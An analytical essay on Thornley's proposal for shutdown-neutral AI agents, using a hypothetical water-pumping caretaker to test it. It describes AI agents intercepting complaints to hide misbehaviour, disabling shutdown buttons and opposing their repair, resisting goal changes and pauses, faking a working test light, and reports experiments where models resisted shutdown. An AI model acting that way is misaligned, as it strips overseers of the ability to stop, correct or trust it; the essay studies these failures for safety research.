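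Even the proof of plain Neutrality relies on the principle against costly shifts, which Thornley illustrates with the ice cream shop and which applies to lotteries that split into finitely many pieces. An agent that might run for any number of days needs a version for infinitely many. This extension seems mild, since paying to bias the shop's wheel makes no more sense when the wheel has more flavours. Sami Petersen's alternative derivation may not need extending. Thornley describes its main principle, *Comparability Class Dominance*, as comparing two lotteries within each class of trajectories that the agent can rank against one another. For a POST-agent, each class contains the runs of one length, and Thornley's rough statement of the principle doesn't limit the number of classes.

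The step from Neutrality to Neutrality+ is harder to extend to infinitely many lengths. Thornley's proof starts from a lottery that gives each of the *n* possible lengths a chance of 1/*n*, then moves utility between lengths. With infinitely many lengths, no such lottery exists, because equal positive chances would add up to infinity.

Unequal chances don't work as a substitute, and trying them exposes a flaw in one of Thornley's assumptions. Thornley assumes that an agent indifferent between two lotteries with the same probabilities of each length remains indifferent when a third lottery might replace either. Take Early and Late again, which each have an even chance of lasting one timestep or two. Early pays a dollar only if the run is short, and Late pays a dollar only if it is long. Suppose the agent is indifferent between them, and then suppose that a one-timestep run that pays nothing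 replaces each of them half of the time.

The assumption implies that the agent is still indifferent. But Early now pays its dollar in only a third of the one-timestep runs, while Late still pays its dollar in every two-timestep run. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares 1/3 + 0 with 0 + 1, so it should prefer Late. The assumption, as Thornley words it, therefore contradicts the condition he uses it to prove, even with only two trajectory lengths.

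Thornley can avoid the contradiction by restricting his assumption to cases where the third lottery either shares no lengths with the other two or gives each length the same probability as they do. His proof for finitely many lengths needs only these cases, and so does his proof that one pair of lotteries determines the exchange rate between two lengths. But the narrower assumption lets him move utility between two lengths only when they are equally likely.

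A partial extension is still possible. Consider an option that loses some utility today and gains more on a fixed later date. It is worse than doing nothing only at the finitely many lengths that end before the gain. If its total score is higher, there is some length *N* by which its gains have outweighed its losses. We can give the lengths up to *N* equal probability, spread the rest over longer runs, and move utility only among the first *N* lengths. This takes finitely many moves, so if Neutrality is extended to infinitely many lengths, the caretaker must prefer the option.

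This argument also applies to the caretaker with equal weights and no cap. The extended conditions themselves imply that it would give up 1 now for 1.01 in a million days, so developers couldn't avoid the endless postponement just by finding a better way to compare two infinite scores.

The same method doesn't show that the caretaker will turn down a *bad* investment. Doing nothing then has the higher score, but it is worse than investing at every length after the payment date. There are infinitely many such lengths, and a finite number of moves can't make up the shortfall at all of them.

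Allowing infinitely many moves without restriction would lead to a contradiction. Suppose one unit of utility moves from one-day runs to two-day runs, then to three-day runs, and so on forever. The agent is indifferent to each move. But after all the moves, one-day runs are worse than they were and no other runs are better, so by Neutrality the agent must prefer the lottery it started with.

This trick isn't possible if the as-if expected lifetime is finite and the value of a day is bounded. The maximum utility of a run of *l* days is then proportional to *l* × *w*(*l*), which shrinks towards zero, so runs beyond some length can't hold the whole unit that the trick passes on. It is then safe to add a *continuity* condition. Suppose the agent prefers A to every lottery that matches B up to a cutoff length and matches A beyond it, once the cutoff is long enough. The agent must then find A at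 least as good as B.

With this condition, the proof also covers refusals. Let A be a slightly worsened version of doing nothing, and let B be the bad investment. A still beats B once the comparison includes enough lengths, so the caretaker finds A at least as good as B. It prefers doing nothing to A, so it also prefers doing nothing to B. This repair looks reasonable, but it adds a requirement that Thornley doesn't mention: the agent's preferences must not depend on what happens only in arbitrarily long runs.

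### The run in which shutdown never comes

So far the sums have included only runs that end. The caretaker presumably also gives some probability to never receiving the shutdown signal. Suppose developers give this endless run a positive weight and score it by adding up its good days. The endless run includes every day, so its weight adds to every *W*(*t*), and the as-if survival curve levels off above zero. If 1% of the total weight is on the endless run, the caretaker acts as though it had a 1% chance of running forever. The as-if expected lifetime is then infinite, whatever other weights the developers chose.

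Neutrality+ also requires a finite-valued utility function for endless runs, so the agent's preferences among them must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. These include *Completeness* and *Continuity* (distinct from the condition introduced above). Roughly, Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B for certain.

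The total isn't a function of this kind, because it is infinite for any endless run with a good day in every ten. The long-run average is never infinite here, but nothing the caretaker does for a limited time changes it. Some runs also have no long-run average. If the pumps work for one day, fail for two, work for four, fail for eight, and keep doubling, the average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

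Economists who study growth without a final date have used a third method, the *overtaking* criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965) set out in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*. Roughly, one stream is better than another if its running total moves ahead on some day and stays ahead. Under this criterion, a single lost day does make a stream worse. However, the criterion can't rank the doubling pattern against pumps that always run at half capacity, because neither running total stays ahead, so Completeness fails.

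Continuity also fails. A one in a million chance of good days forever overtakes one certain good day followed by nothing, because the gamble's expected running total grows by a millionth each day and passes 1, the value of the certain good day, after a million days. The same is true of any positive chance, however small, so no finite utilities can represent these preferences.

A better formula wouldn't remove the difficulty. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra's *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003) proves that no real-valued function of infinite streams can have two attractive properties at once: always rising when some periods get better and none get worse, and staying the same when two periods swap their values. The paper is about fairness between generations, but the theorem also applies to a caretaker's days. The caretaker's utility function for the endless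 run must either ignore some improvements, as the average does, or treat some days as more important than others.

Discounting is a form of the second choice, and seems the most practical answer. If the endless run's score is *r*(1) + γ*r*(2) + γ²*r*(3) + …, it is finite as long as daily values are bounded. If the finite lengths have geometric weights with the same γ, adding the endless run multiplies every day's weight by the same amount. This leaves the caretaker's choices unchanged, provided each day's value doesn't depend on the length of the run.

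Developers could instead give the endless run no weight. The caretaker would then ignore anything that mattered only if the signal never came, such as preparing the station in case the engineers abandon it. This would violate Neutrality whenever such preparation would not make the runs that end any worse.

Hardware failure offers a more limited solution. Thornley defines a trajectory's length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so if a car destroys a robot and no signal ever comes, the trajectory's length is still "never". Suppose the caretaker's hardware has at least a one in 10,000 chance of failing permanently each day, whatever the caretaker does. Its expected number of good days without a shutdown signal is then at most 10,000, so the plain total is finite. But this depends on the hardware. If the caretaker could keep reducing the chance of failure quickly enough, the total would be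 infinite again.

### Will a neutral agent pay for upkeep?

Looking after a pumping station mostly means giving something up now to avoid trouble later. Suppose the caretaker loses one good day by doing an overhaul today, but the overhaul prevents a burst main 200 days from now that would do as much harm as losing three good days. The overhaul leaves the caretaker one good day worse off if the engineers shut it down before the main would have burst, and two good days better off in every longer run.

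This is Thornley's choice between Exploit and Invest, extended to infinitely many possible trajectory lengths. Plain Neutrality doesn't settle it, so a caretaker with no other preferences between the two would choose at random. One objection is that such a constraint would severely limit an agent, because most upkeep uses resources first and brings benefits later, so the caretaker would leave much of it undone.

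Thornley replies that Neutrality leaves such choices to a further condition, such as Neutrality+. This answers the general objection, but the caretaker's decision about the overhaul then depends entirely on its length weights. With geometric weights at γ = 0.99, the prevented damage is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.40 of a good day, and the caretaker refuses. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 2.46 good days, and the caretaker accepts.

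The weights of the different lengths show why. At 0.99, runs of 200 days or fewer have about 87% of the total weight, and the caretaker loses a day in each of them. Longer runs each gain two days, but they have too little weight, about 13%, to make up for the loss. At 0.999, the shorter runs have only about 18% of the weight.

The break-even point is γ ≈ 0.9945, which corresponds to an as-if expected lifetime of about 182 days. More generally, a caretaker with geometric weights accepts an *R*-fold return after *T* days only if its as-if expected lifetime is longer than about *T*/ln *R*. For a threefold return after ten years, that is about nine years. Even at γ = 0.999, where the as-if lifetime is 1,000 days, the caretaker would require roughly a 39-fold return after ten years, which replacing old pipes would rarely provide.

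The caretaker's choice doesn't depend on the true chance of shutdown. Suppose the engineers put that chance at 0.001 per day and tell the caretaker. It then has about an 82% chance of reaching day 201, so the overhaul would save an expected 2.46 good days and lose one, but a caretaker with γ = 0.99 will still refuse it.

Thornley's claim that neutral+ agents can be useful is conditional on developers setting the as-if probability of early shutdown to be small. This condition matters a great deal for an indefinite responsibility, because even an as-if shutdown probability of 1% a day leads the caretaker to neglect almost everything that pays off more than a year ahead.

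Setting γ very close to 1 creates its own problem. Thornley criticises some earlier proposals, by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, because their agents act as though they were certain never to be shut down. Such agents make long-term investments even when they are extremely likely to be shut down before the investments pay off. A neutral+ caretaker with a nearly flat survival curve would do nearly the same. If the engineers planned to switch it off next month, it would still give up a good day today for a benefit due in 200 days. Telling it about the plan wouldn't change that choice, so the developers would have to change its weights.

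So the best developers can do is match the as-if curve to the shutdown schedule they expect, and update it when the schedule changes. With a good match, the caretaker should invest about as much as an ordinary maximiser that took its chances of shutdown as given. But this requires considerable precision. At γ = 0.99, a good day in a 1,000-day run should count about as much as four seconds of good pumping in a one-day run.

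Better weights wouldn't answer Thorstad's objection that neutral agents give up the benefits of running for longer. Weights can make the caretaker as patient as its developers like in accepting early losses for later gains within a run, but no choice of weights will make it give anything up just to lengthen the run. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges a related limit in its measure of usefulness. The expected number of coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but to do well on that measure, an agent would have to choose the longer run whenever it offered more coins, which would violate POST.

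## Does a neutral agent look after a long-running duty well?

Well-chosen length weights can make a neutral+ caretaker patient, but they don't make it careful to avoid causing its own shutdown. Thornley suggests imagining how you would behave if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at each moment. You would still save and invest, but you might also become quite reckless.

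In his example, *Work or Steal*, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. If it works, it adds $1 at the first timestep, and people will almost certainly leave it running. If it steals, it adds $2, but people will almost certainly shut it down before the second timestep. If it reaches the second timestep, it adds another $100, whichever option it chose.

| Option | Balance if it runs for one timestep | Balance if it runs for two | Expected balance |
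|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

Stealing leaves the user a dollar better off at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent always steals, even though this cuts the expected balance from $100 to $3. Changing the length weights wouldn't help, because an option that is better at every length scores higher under any positive weights. Thornley accepts that this is a downside of Neutrality.

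### Recklessness in an endless job

A caretaker could face a choice like this on any day of its service. Suppose its score counts only the water it delivers, and it can deliver 10% more by running the pumps at full power through the night, against the town's noise rules. Residents complain to the engineers, and the daily hazard rises from 0.001 to 0.1. (Thornley doesn't discuss this case or the other caretaker cases below, which apply his definitions.)

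A run of *l* days is worth 1.1 × *l* with the noise and *l* without it, so a neutral caretaker makes the noise. If it kept quiet, it would provide 1,000 good days on average (1/0.001). By making the noise, it provides the equivalent of 11 (1.1/0.1). An agent maximising its expected total would accept a 10% gain only if the hazard stayed below 0.0011.

The loss from the caretaker's recklessness has no upper limit, because it grows with the time the engineers would otherwise have kept the caretaker on. If the hazard on quiet nights were 0.0001, the town would give up 10,000 good days for only 11. The caretaker would accept the same rise in the hazard even for 0.1% more water, and the town would then get about 10 good days.

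Neutral agents are reckless about being shut down, but not about being disabled in other ways. Thornley describes a trash-collecting robot that can cross a busy road at once or wait for the traffic to clear. If it crosses at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of four timesteps and a 50% chance of being wrecked and earning nothing. If it waits, it earns nothing at the first timestep and 1 at each of the other three. The shutdown signal arrives at the same time in every case, so the robot compares an expected total of 2 with a certain total of 3, and waits. A patient caretaker would likewise avoid burning out its motors, because the lost water would count against it in every run that continued long enough.

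### Keeping the engineers satisfied

An employee might work carefully partly to keep the job. This motive can be legitimate, and Thornley counts an agent as resisting shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. A neutral agent won't accept worse performance to avoid shutdown in either way. Suppose the engineers like to receive a daily summary, and writing it reduces the caretaker's pumping by 1% but halves the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0005. The summary would raise the expected total from 1,000 good days to 0.99/0.0005, or 1,980. But it would also make a run of any given length 1% worse, so the caretaker doesn't write it.

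Developers can train the caretaker to value the summary for its own sake, or to value the engineers knowing how the station is doing. It would then write summaries whether or not they affected the hazard. But neither the prospect of being kept on nor the threat of being switched off can motivate it.

This has an important advantage, which becomes clear if the caretaker can also make its noise secretly. Suppose it can intercept the residents' complaints before the engineers see them, which takes 2% of a normal day's water and keeps the hazard at 0.001.

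| Practice | Value per day | Daily hazard | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet nights | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Noisy nights, openly | 1.10 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Noisy nights, complaints intercepted | 1.08 | 0.001 | 1,080 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would intercept the complaints and might keep the town awake for years. The neutral caretaker prefers to make noise openly, because doing so is worth more at every trajectory length. The engineers therefore notice and switch it off after about ten days. Thornley expects any resistance to shutdown to be similarly visible, because the way to resist that takes the least effort is usually easy to notice.

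If threats of shutdown had no effect, engineers might try a milder penalty, such as locking the caretaker out of the pumps for five days whenever they caught it being noisy, without sending the shutdown signal. This penalty does influence the caretaker, because the idle days lower its score in every run long enough to include them. With a 10% chance of being caught each night, open noise yields the equivalent of about 11 good days in every 15, or 0.73 a day, while intercepting the complaints still yields 1.08. A patient neutral+ caretaker would therefore start hiding its noise, which it had no reason to do when the engineers' only response was to shut it down.

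### Announced retirement

A good worker who learns that the job ends next month stops taking on year-long projects. A neutral+ caretaker doesn't adjust this way, because it ignores how likely each trajectory length is.

Suppose a caretaker has a daily discount factor of 0.999, and its engineers tell it on day 1 that they are 99% likely to shut it down on day 30. It can give up 5 good days' worth of water now in exchange for 20 on day 100. It values the later water at 20 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 18.1, so it accepts. Since it has at most a 1% chance of reaching day 100, the expected return is at most 0.2 good days' worth.

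The losses could add up. If the caretaker could swap each day's entire output for four times as much 70 days later, it would make that swap every day until its retirement. The town would go without water for the whole month, with a 99% chance of never getting any of it back.

The caretaker would also neglect its handover, even if developers made its score include the value of what it leaves behind, such as notes for the next operator. Suppose that on day 29 it can spend one good day writing notes that would save its successor 20 good days if the handover happens on day 30, but would be out of date after that. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would value these notes at 19.8 good days. The neutral+ caretaker acts as though its run had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending on day 30, so it values the notes at about 0.02 of a good day and doesn't write them.

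Thornley criticised Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for investing in this way. His own proposal avoids the mistake if the developers know the shutdown date before training. They can then put 99% of the total length weight on 30-day runs, so that day 100 counts at most 1% as much as day 1 and the caretaker turns down the investment. By Thornley's description, the rival agents act as though shutdown were certain not to happen, so their developers can't make this adjustment. But if the date is announced only after the caretaker is in service, the caretaker makes the same mistake as the rival agents.

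Developers might try to train a caretaker to respond to retirement announcements, but this would give it a strong reason to stop the engineers from making them. POST allows any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so developers could make days after an announced retirement date count for only 1% of their usual value. The caretaker would then refuse the investment as soon as it heard the announcement. But the announcement would also reduce the value of a 200-day run of good days from 200 to about 32. A bonus could compensate the caretaker, but it would have to match the loss exactly, and Thornley's proposal was supposed to avoid that kind of fine-tuning.

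The engineers could instead change the caretaker's length weights while it is running. Under its current weights, the investment is worth a net 13.1 good days, but the new weights would make it decline the investment. It would therefore give up as much as 13 good days to prevent the change. Neutrality removes the caretaker's reason to avoid shutdown, but not its reason to avoid being altered while it keeps running. It is safer to send the shutdown signal first and retrain it afterwards.

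### Is the safety tax as high as Thorstad claims?

Thorstad's objection starts from a different kind of loss. In his grid world, conventional training would often produce an agent that presses the button to extend its run from two timesteps to five, and so collects both available coins. An agent trained to satisfy POST presses the button only half the time.

Thorstad says the loss can be made arbitrarily high, which is true of the number of coins lost. If the short run yields one coin and the long run yields 100, choosing at random yields 50.5 on average instead of 100. If the long run yields a million coins, the agent loses about half a million. But an agent that picks between two lengths with equal probability never loses, on average, more than half of what the best choice would bring, while the noisy caretaker loses about 99%.

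It is doubtful that a deployed agent would choose at random. On Thornley's account, a competent agent never regards a length as impossible, so pressing the button only makes the longer run more likely. Suppose that pressing raises the chance of the longer run from 1% to 99%, but the detour makes the agent miss the one coin it could collect in a short run. In a long run, the agent gets 100 coins either way. A neutral agent never presses this button, because pressing loses it a coin in a short run and gains it nothing in a long one. It collects about 2 coins on average, compared with 99 if it had pressed.

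Thorstad's example therefore understates the problem for deployed agents. The agent would choose at random only if pressing the button had no downside at any run length. If there is any downside, the agent consistently refuses to extend its run, and the share of the available value it loses can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

*Towards shutdownable agents* reports some experimental evidence of this pattern. In one test, two language models could accept lower scores at each length in return for a better chance of a longer run. One prompt asks for a mayor's speech, which will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The chance of early shutdown is 60%. The model can spend time reducing this to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8.

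Training for POST lowered the average probability of giving something up to change the odds from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the models had become random, these figures would be close to 0.5. By design, changing the odds always raised the expected score in the test, from 6.0 to 6.5 in the speech example. Every refusal counted as a success for Neutrality therefore also gave up some expected score, which is a small instance of Thorstad's tax.

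The town's engineers can avoid the problem in the grid world by leaving the caretaker switched on. The problem of recklessness is harder to avoid, because the caretaker's own behaviour makes them want to press the button, and they would have to put up with the noise to keep the water.

Thorstad doesn't object to every safety tax. He thinks people may accept one for necessary improvements such as privacy protection, but doubts that anyone has made the case for this one. One of his examples is an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad concludes that a single study of a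 harmless task is weak evidence about situations where resistance would be catastrophic.

He is probably right that it doesn't settle the matter, but the mixed result shouldn't much reassure a town choosing a caretaker. The choice depends largely on how sure the town is that the caretaker has learned the right goal. If its score captured everything the residents cared about, and its only reason to keep running was to serve them, neutrality could deprive them of 989 of their 1,000 good days. If the score left out their sleep, an ordinary maximiser would intercept their complaints, while a neutral caretaker would misbehave briefly and openly, which would be much easier to correct.

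### Shutting the agent down and retraining it

Thornley gives three replies to the problem of recklessness. One is that any approach to alignment will sometimes produce choices that people dislike, unless it fully succeeds in making agents do what people want. This is fair, but in *Work or Steal* Neutrality itself leads the agent to throw away the $100, even though the agent values the balance at each trajectory length just as the user does.

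He also argues that the damage is limited because the agent lets people shut it down after a bad choice. This means people can stop a harmful agent, but it doesn't limit how much harm the agent does before they shut it down. For example, a caretaker could do a great deal of harm by contaminating the water supply on its first day.

His most substantial reply is that people can retrain the agent once they have shut it down. In *Work or Steal*, they could teach it to avoid illegal actions as well as to earn money, which would lower the value of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0. Working is then better at both lengths, so a neutral agent works. The town's engineers could likewise teach the caretaker that a noisy night is bad. Any penalty above 0.1 of a good day would be enough.

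Thornley thinks this partly answers the common worry that developers must get AI alignment right on the first critical try because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. Under his proposal, developers have to get only POST right the first time. They can then try as many times as they like to make the agent useful.

Retraining works best when the engineers press the shutdown button because of something the caretaker's score omits. Sometimes the score omits nothing relevant. For example, running the pumps harder might break no rules and disturb nobody, but occasionally trip an automatic safety switch that sends the shutdown signal. Its only fault is that it shortens the caretaker's service, which a neutral agent doesn't care about. Developers would have to teach the caretaker to dislike this and every other harmless practice that can trigger a shutdown.

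Training the caretaker on a general rule, such as disliking anything that raises the chance of shutdown, would cause problems even if it were quicker. If the caretaker disliked a high chance of shutdown for its own sake, it would give up some pumping to lower that chance, and would no longer be neutral in practice. Thornley says that developers need to avoid preferences that value shutdown-resisting actions for their own sake, and this would be one of them. Penalising only *increases* in the chance of shutdown would give the caretaker a reason to hide faults, because reporting one honestly can make shutdown more likely.

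Each round of retraining also interrupts the service. If a round took two weeks, during which nobody ran the pumps, and the caretaker needed one for each of twenty reckless habits, the town would lose 280 days of service. That is a lot for a one-year project, but a one-off loss matters less the longer the service runs. In this respect, the reply suits an indefinite responsibility better than a short job.

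But the town will keep changing, and each change could give the caretaker a new opportunity to be reckless. Suppose such an opportunity appears after every hundred days of normal service, and the engineers take ten days on average to press the button. Each cycle then lasts 124 days, and the pumps are idle for 14 of them. That is about 41 idle days a year, and the loss doesn't shrink over time.

Developers could shorten the gaps by retraining a copy of the caretaker while human operators or a simple automatic controller ran the pumps. They could also test each new version for reckless behaviour before putting it in charge, which should mean fewer interruptions. A town without such a fallback would lose its water whenever the engineers pressed the button, so they might put up with the noise and never start the retraining.

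## Does it still accept shutdown when staying in operation is its job?

The engineers can retrain a reckless caretaker only if they can stop it first. A neutral agent won't give anything up to keep itself running. But much of a caretaker's ordinary work is keeping the station running, and some of that work could also make the caretaker harder to stop.

Thornley proves that neutral agents allow shutdown when Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) holds. ReSIC pairs each way of resisting, R, with a way of allowing shutdown, A, that is at least as good at every trajectory length and better at some. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers A to R, and Maximality then implies that it never chooses R, whatever other options it has.

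Thornley expects ReSIC to hold almost always because resisting takes resources away from the agent's work. If the caretaker spends an hour talking an engineer out of pressing the button, it loses an hour of cleaning filters. He argues similarly that neutral agents won't go out of their way to cause their own shutdown.

This proof doesn't depend on the number of good days ahead. Even if the conversation would gain it ten thousand good days, the caretaker would still clean the filters. An endless job therefore doesn't, in itself, give a neutral agent a reason to resist shutdown. The argument is weaker where it assumes that effort spent on resisting takes effort away from the job.

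### Upkeep that gets in the way of shutdown

Thornley describes an exception, *Paperclip Factory*. An agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts the agent down. The agent is already putting all its resources into paperclips, so it has no better alternative. If building there counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false.

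Upkeep can produce the same situation. (The caretaker cases below apply Thornley's definitions to situations he doesn't discuss.) Suppose the town's electricity supply is unreliable, so that an average day is worth 0.9 instead of 1. The caretaker can install backup power, which raises every day's value to 1, but the installation takes 0.1 off the first day's value. A run of *l* days is then worth *l* − 0.1 with the backup and 0.9 × *l* without it. The two are equal for a one-day run, and the backup is better for every longer run, so a neutral caretaker always installs it.

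Suppose the new wiring happens to disconnect the only shutdown button. The caretaker still installs the backup, because its choice doesn't depend on the effect on shutdown. It also wouldn't go to any trouble to keep the button connected. If a different layout would leave the button working but meant giving up 0.12 of a good day instead of 0.1, the caretaker would always choose the layout that disconnects the button, to save the equivalent of about half an hour's pumping.

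Such cases are probably rare among the caretaker's daily choices, most of which have nothing to do with the button. But a caretaker may alter its station for decades, so it has many more occasions to rewire something than an agent that books a flight. Making a service reliable largely means ensuring that it keeps running after losing any one part, and a shutdown button often works by removing such a part.

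Thornley replies that this kind of resistance is accidental, since the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. How well this works in a long job depends on whether anyone checks the shutdown mechanisms. Suppose that in any year, ordinary upkeep has a 10% chance of disabling each working mechanism, independently of the others.

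| Shutdown mechanisms | Chance of losing all within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, never checked | 10% | 65% | 88% |
| Five, never checked | 0.001% | 12% | 52% |
| Five, checked and repaired every year | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Extra shutdown mechanisms protect a one-year project very well, but over twenty years they do little unless the engineers also repair them. A neutral caretaker won't make the repairs, because fixing a broken button uses resources and only changes how likely each trajectory length is. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the shutdown problem, calls for agents that tend to repair such safety measures, or at least report that they have broken. Thornley deliberately sets that wider aim aside.

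The caretaker might even oppose a repair. If the engineers could reconnect the button only by removing the backup power, the caretaker would lose 0.1 of a good day on every later day of its run. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, avoiding that loss is worth 99.9 good days to it. The caretaker first interfered with the button by accident, but it now has a reason to stop the engineers from repairing it.

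The mechanisms are also unlikely to fail independently if they all interrupt something the pumps need. The same goal of steady pumping would then lead the caretaker to protect the power supply, the network connection and the control computer. A separate line that carried only the shutdown signal would be safer, because disabling it would not help the pumps.

Thornley suggests that developers also train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, and argues that even a weak and patchy aversion would make ReSIC true in more situations. In an endless job, however, a one-off aversion is weighed against a benefit that continues indefinitely. If the caretaker disliked disconnecting the button as much as losing one good day, the backup would still be better in every run longer than eleven days. The same aversion would outweigh the backup's gain of only 0.4 in a five-day job. It would also make the caretaker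 choose the safer layout, which gives up only 0.02 more.

A penalty that applies every day works better. If each day with a disconnected button loses 0.2, the backup lowers the value of every day, so the caretaker turns the backup down unless it can keep the button connected. The penalty also gives it a reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues are wary of penalties because an agent that wants to avoid correction will search for ways around the penalty's wording. A neutral caretaker doesn't have that underlying aim, so its search for a way to keep the backup might well end with the safer layout, but it could also end with a faulty test light that made the button appear to work.

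In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proposes strict priorities instead. His agents rank keeping the off switch accessible above any reward for the task. Such an agent would reject the first layout no matter how much water it saved. It would also accept any loss of water for a tiny improvement in access to the switch, unless something stopped it from looking for such improvements.

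These remedies all assume that the caretaker doesn't value resistance for its own sake. With an indefinite responsibility, a carelessly chosen score could make it do so. Suppose the town rewarded the caretaker each day for how unlikely the station was to stop in future. Disabling the button would then raise its score directly. Rewarding the caretaker for the water it delivers avoids this problem.

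### What counts as shutdown?

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal. A robot that is wrecked without receiving the signal doesn't count as shut down, so its trajectory continues with nothing of value in it. That is why the trash-collecting robot in his *Cross or Wait* example gives up some work to avoid the traffic.

The same reasoning applies whenever something interrupts the caretaker's work without sending the signal. In the table, each event begins tomorrow, the caretaker counts only the good days it provides itself, and its discount factor is 0.999.

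| Event | Does the signal end the run? | Most the caretaker would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Final shutdown signal | Yes | 0 |
| Signal, followed by a restart after five days | Yes | 0 |
| Five-day pause without a signal | No | About 5 good days |
| One-hour restart for an update, without a signal | No | About 0.04, plus any loss it expects from the update |
| Permanent power cut without a signal | No | 999 good days |
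| Signal, followed by replacement | Yes | 0 |
| A newer system takes over while the caretaker stays on | No | 999 good days |

An agent can thus resist a temporary pause more than a permanent shutdown. The caretaker would give up four good days to prevent a five-day pause, but it would give up nothing to prevent a permanent shutdown.

The power cut also complicates the advice to have several shutdown mechanisms. Engineers might pull the plug as a last resort if the button fails, but to a neutral caretaker this is like an ordinary power failure, which it has a strong reason to protect itself against. Each mechanism should therefore send the shutdown signal *before* it cuts off power. An extra mechanism that doesn't do this is still useful, but neutrality gives the caretaker no reason to leave it alone.

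Developers could address the problem with pauses by stopping the clock whenever the agent is inactive, but a neutral robot would then have no reason to avoid being hit by a car. The caretaker would lose nothing during a pause, apart from any damage to the station. But the clock would also stop for a wrecked robot, so a collision would shorten its trajectory instead of filling it with worthless timesteps. In *Cross or Wait*, the robot would cross at once, because crossing yields 4 in a full-length run and waiting yields 3.

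*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses a different definition, in which the key feature of a shutdown state is that the agent can't escape it. By this definition, a permanent power cut is a shutdown and a five-day pause isn't, whether or not anyone sends a signal. An agent that was neutral about shutdown in this sense would accept being unplugged, but it would also have no reason to protect itself from permanent damage. Defining shutdown by a signal lets engineers distinguish the stops they choose from accidents.

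This only works if the agent can recognise the signal. If any message saying "shut down" counted, a prankster could end the caretaker's run, and the caretaker would do nothing to guard against it. *ShutdownMod* lets agents check a cryptographic signature that shows whether a request comes from an authorised operator. If only signed requests count, a forged message that stops the pumps is an interruption like any other, so the caretaker has a reason to protect the station from it.

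Changing a neutral agent's goals also requires the shutdown signal, since the agent may resist changes made while it keeps running. Rubi Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) treats changing an agent's goals as equivalent to shutting it down and replacing it with another AI, but for a neutral agent this is true only if someone sends the signal first. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an agent no incentive to avoid either proper goal updates or shutdown, while neutrality covers only shutdown.

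Engineers could send the signal before every pause, update or replacement. Even though each run would then last only a few weeks, a caretaker with patient length weights would still carry out an overhaul whose benefits take 200 days to arrive, and the town would get those benefits after the restarts. But the caretaker wouldn't prepare for the restarts themselves.

### Stopping, and leaving things in order

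On Thornley's definition, the shutdown signal indicates that the agent should shut itself down. Neutrality keeps the agent from spending resources to delay the signal, but it gives the agent no reason to obey once the signal arrives, because the trajectory's length is then settled. If nothing after the signal counts, the caretaker has no preference between stopping and continuing, so it stops only some of the time. If later pumping does count, the caretaker has a reason to continue.

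This question matters for agents that receive shutdown requests as messages and must act on them. *ShutdownMod* tests this by inserting a request into a recorded run and observing whether the agent halts or continues its task. One reason agents give for continuing is that the task takes priority. A caretaker could always give this reason, because its task never ends.

Hardware could stop the caretaker as soon as the signal arrives, or developers could reward it for stopping. Soares and colleagues show that for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, this reward must be neither too low nor too high, which is called the knife-edge problem. Under POST, no reward for stopping, however large, creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths, so developers need only make stopping worth more than carrying on.

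The next difficulty is deciding what the caretaker should do as it stops. In Thornley's earlier account of the shutdown button, the signal makes the agent shut down immediately. That may suit an agent running on one computer. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. The same problem arises at a pumping station, where stopping every pump at once could damage the pipes and leave homes without water.

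Suppose the caretaker has a fixed two hours after the signal to close valves and write notes for the next operator, and its score includes the result. This would largely solve the handover problem from the previous section, where notes that would save a successor 20 good days were worth only 0.02 to the caretaker the day before its retirement. After the signal, the caretaker knows how long its run was, so it values the notes at the full 20 good days and writes them.

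But it would also have a reason to stop anyone from cutting those two hours short. The wind-down should therefore be brief, with a limited reward and a timer that the caretaker doesn't control. A vague instruction to leave the station safe would be risky. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent whose shutdown policy requires it to dispose of dangerous materials could follow that instruction in a way nobody intended. The caretaker might conclude, for example, that it needed to monitor the station for another year.

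Sometimes the engineers can't wait two hours, so the station needs to be ready for a handover at any time. The caretaker will keep it ready only if its score includes a value for the state it leaves behind. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a score of this form for a different purpose, to learn people's goals from their choices between short pieces of behaviour. The score for each piece is the sum of its rewards plus a value for its final state. In one example, a person may prefer a robot's path with a total reward of −2 to one with a total of −1 because the first makes more progress towards a treasure.

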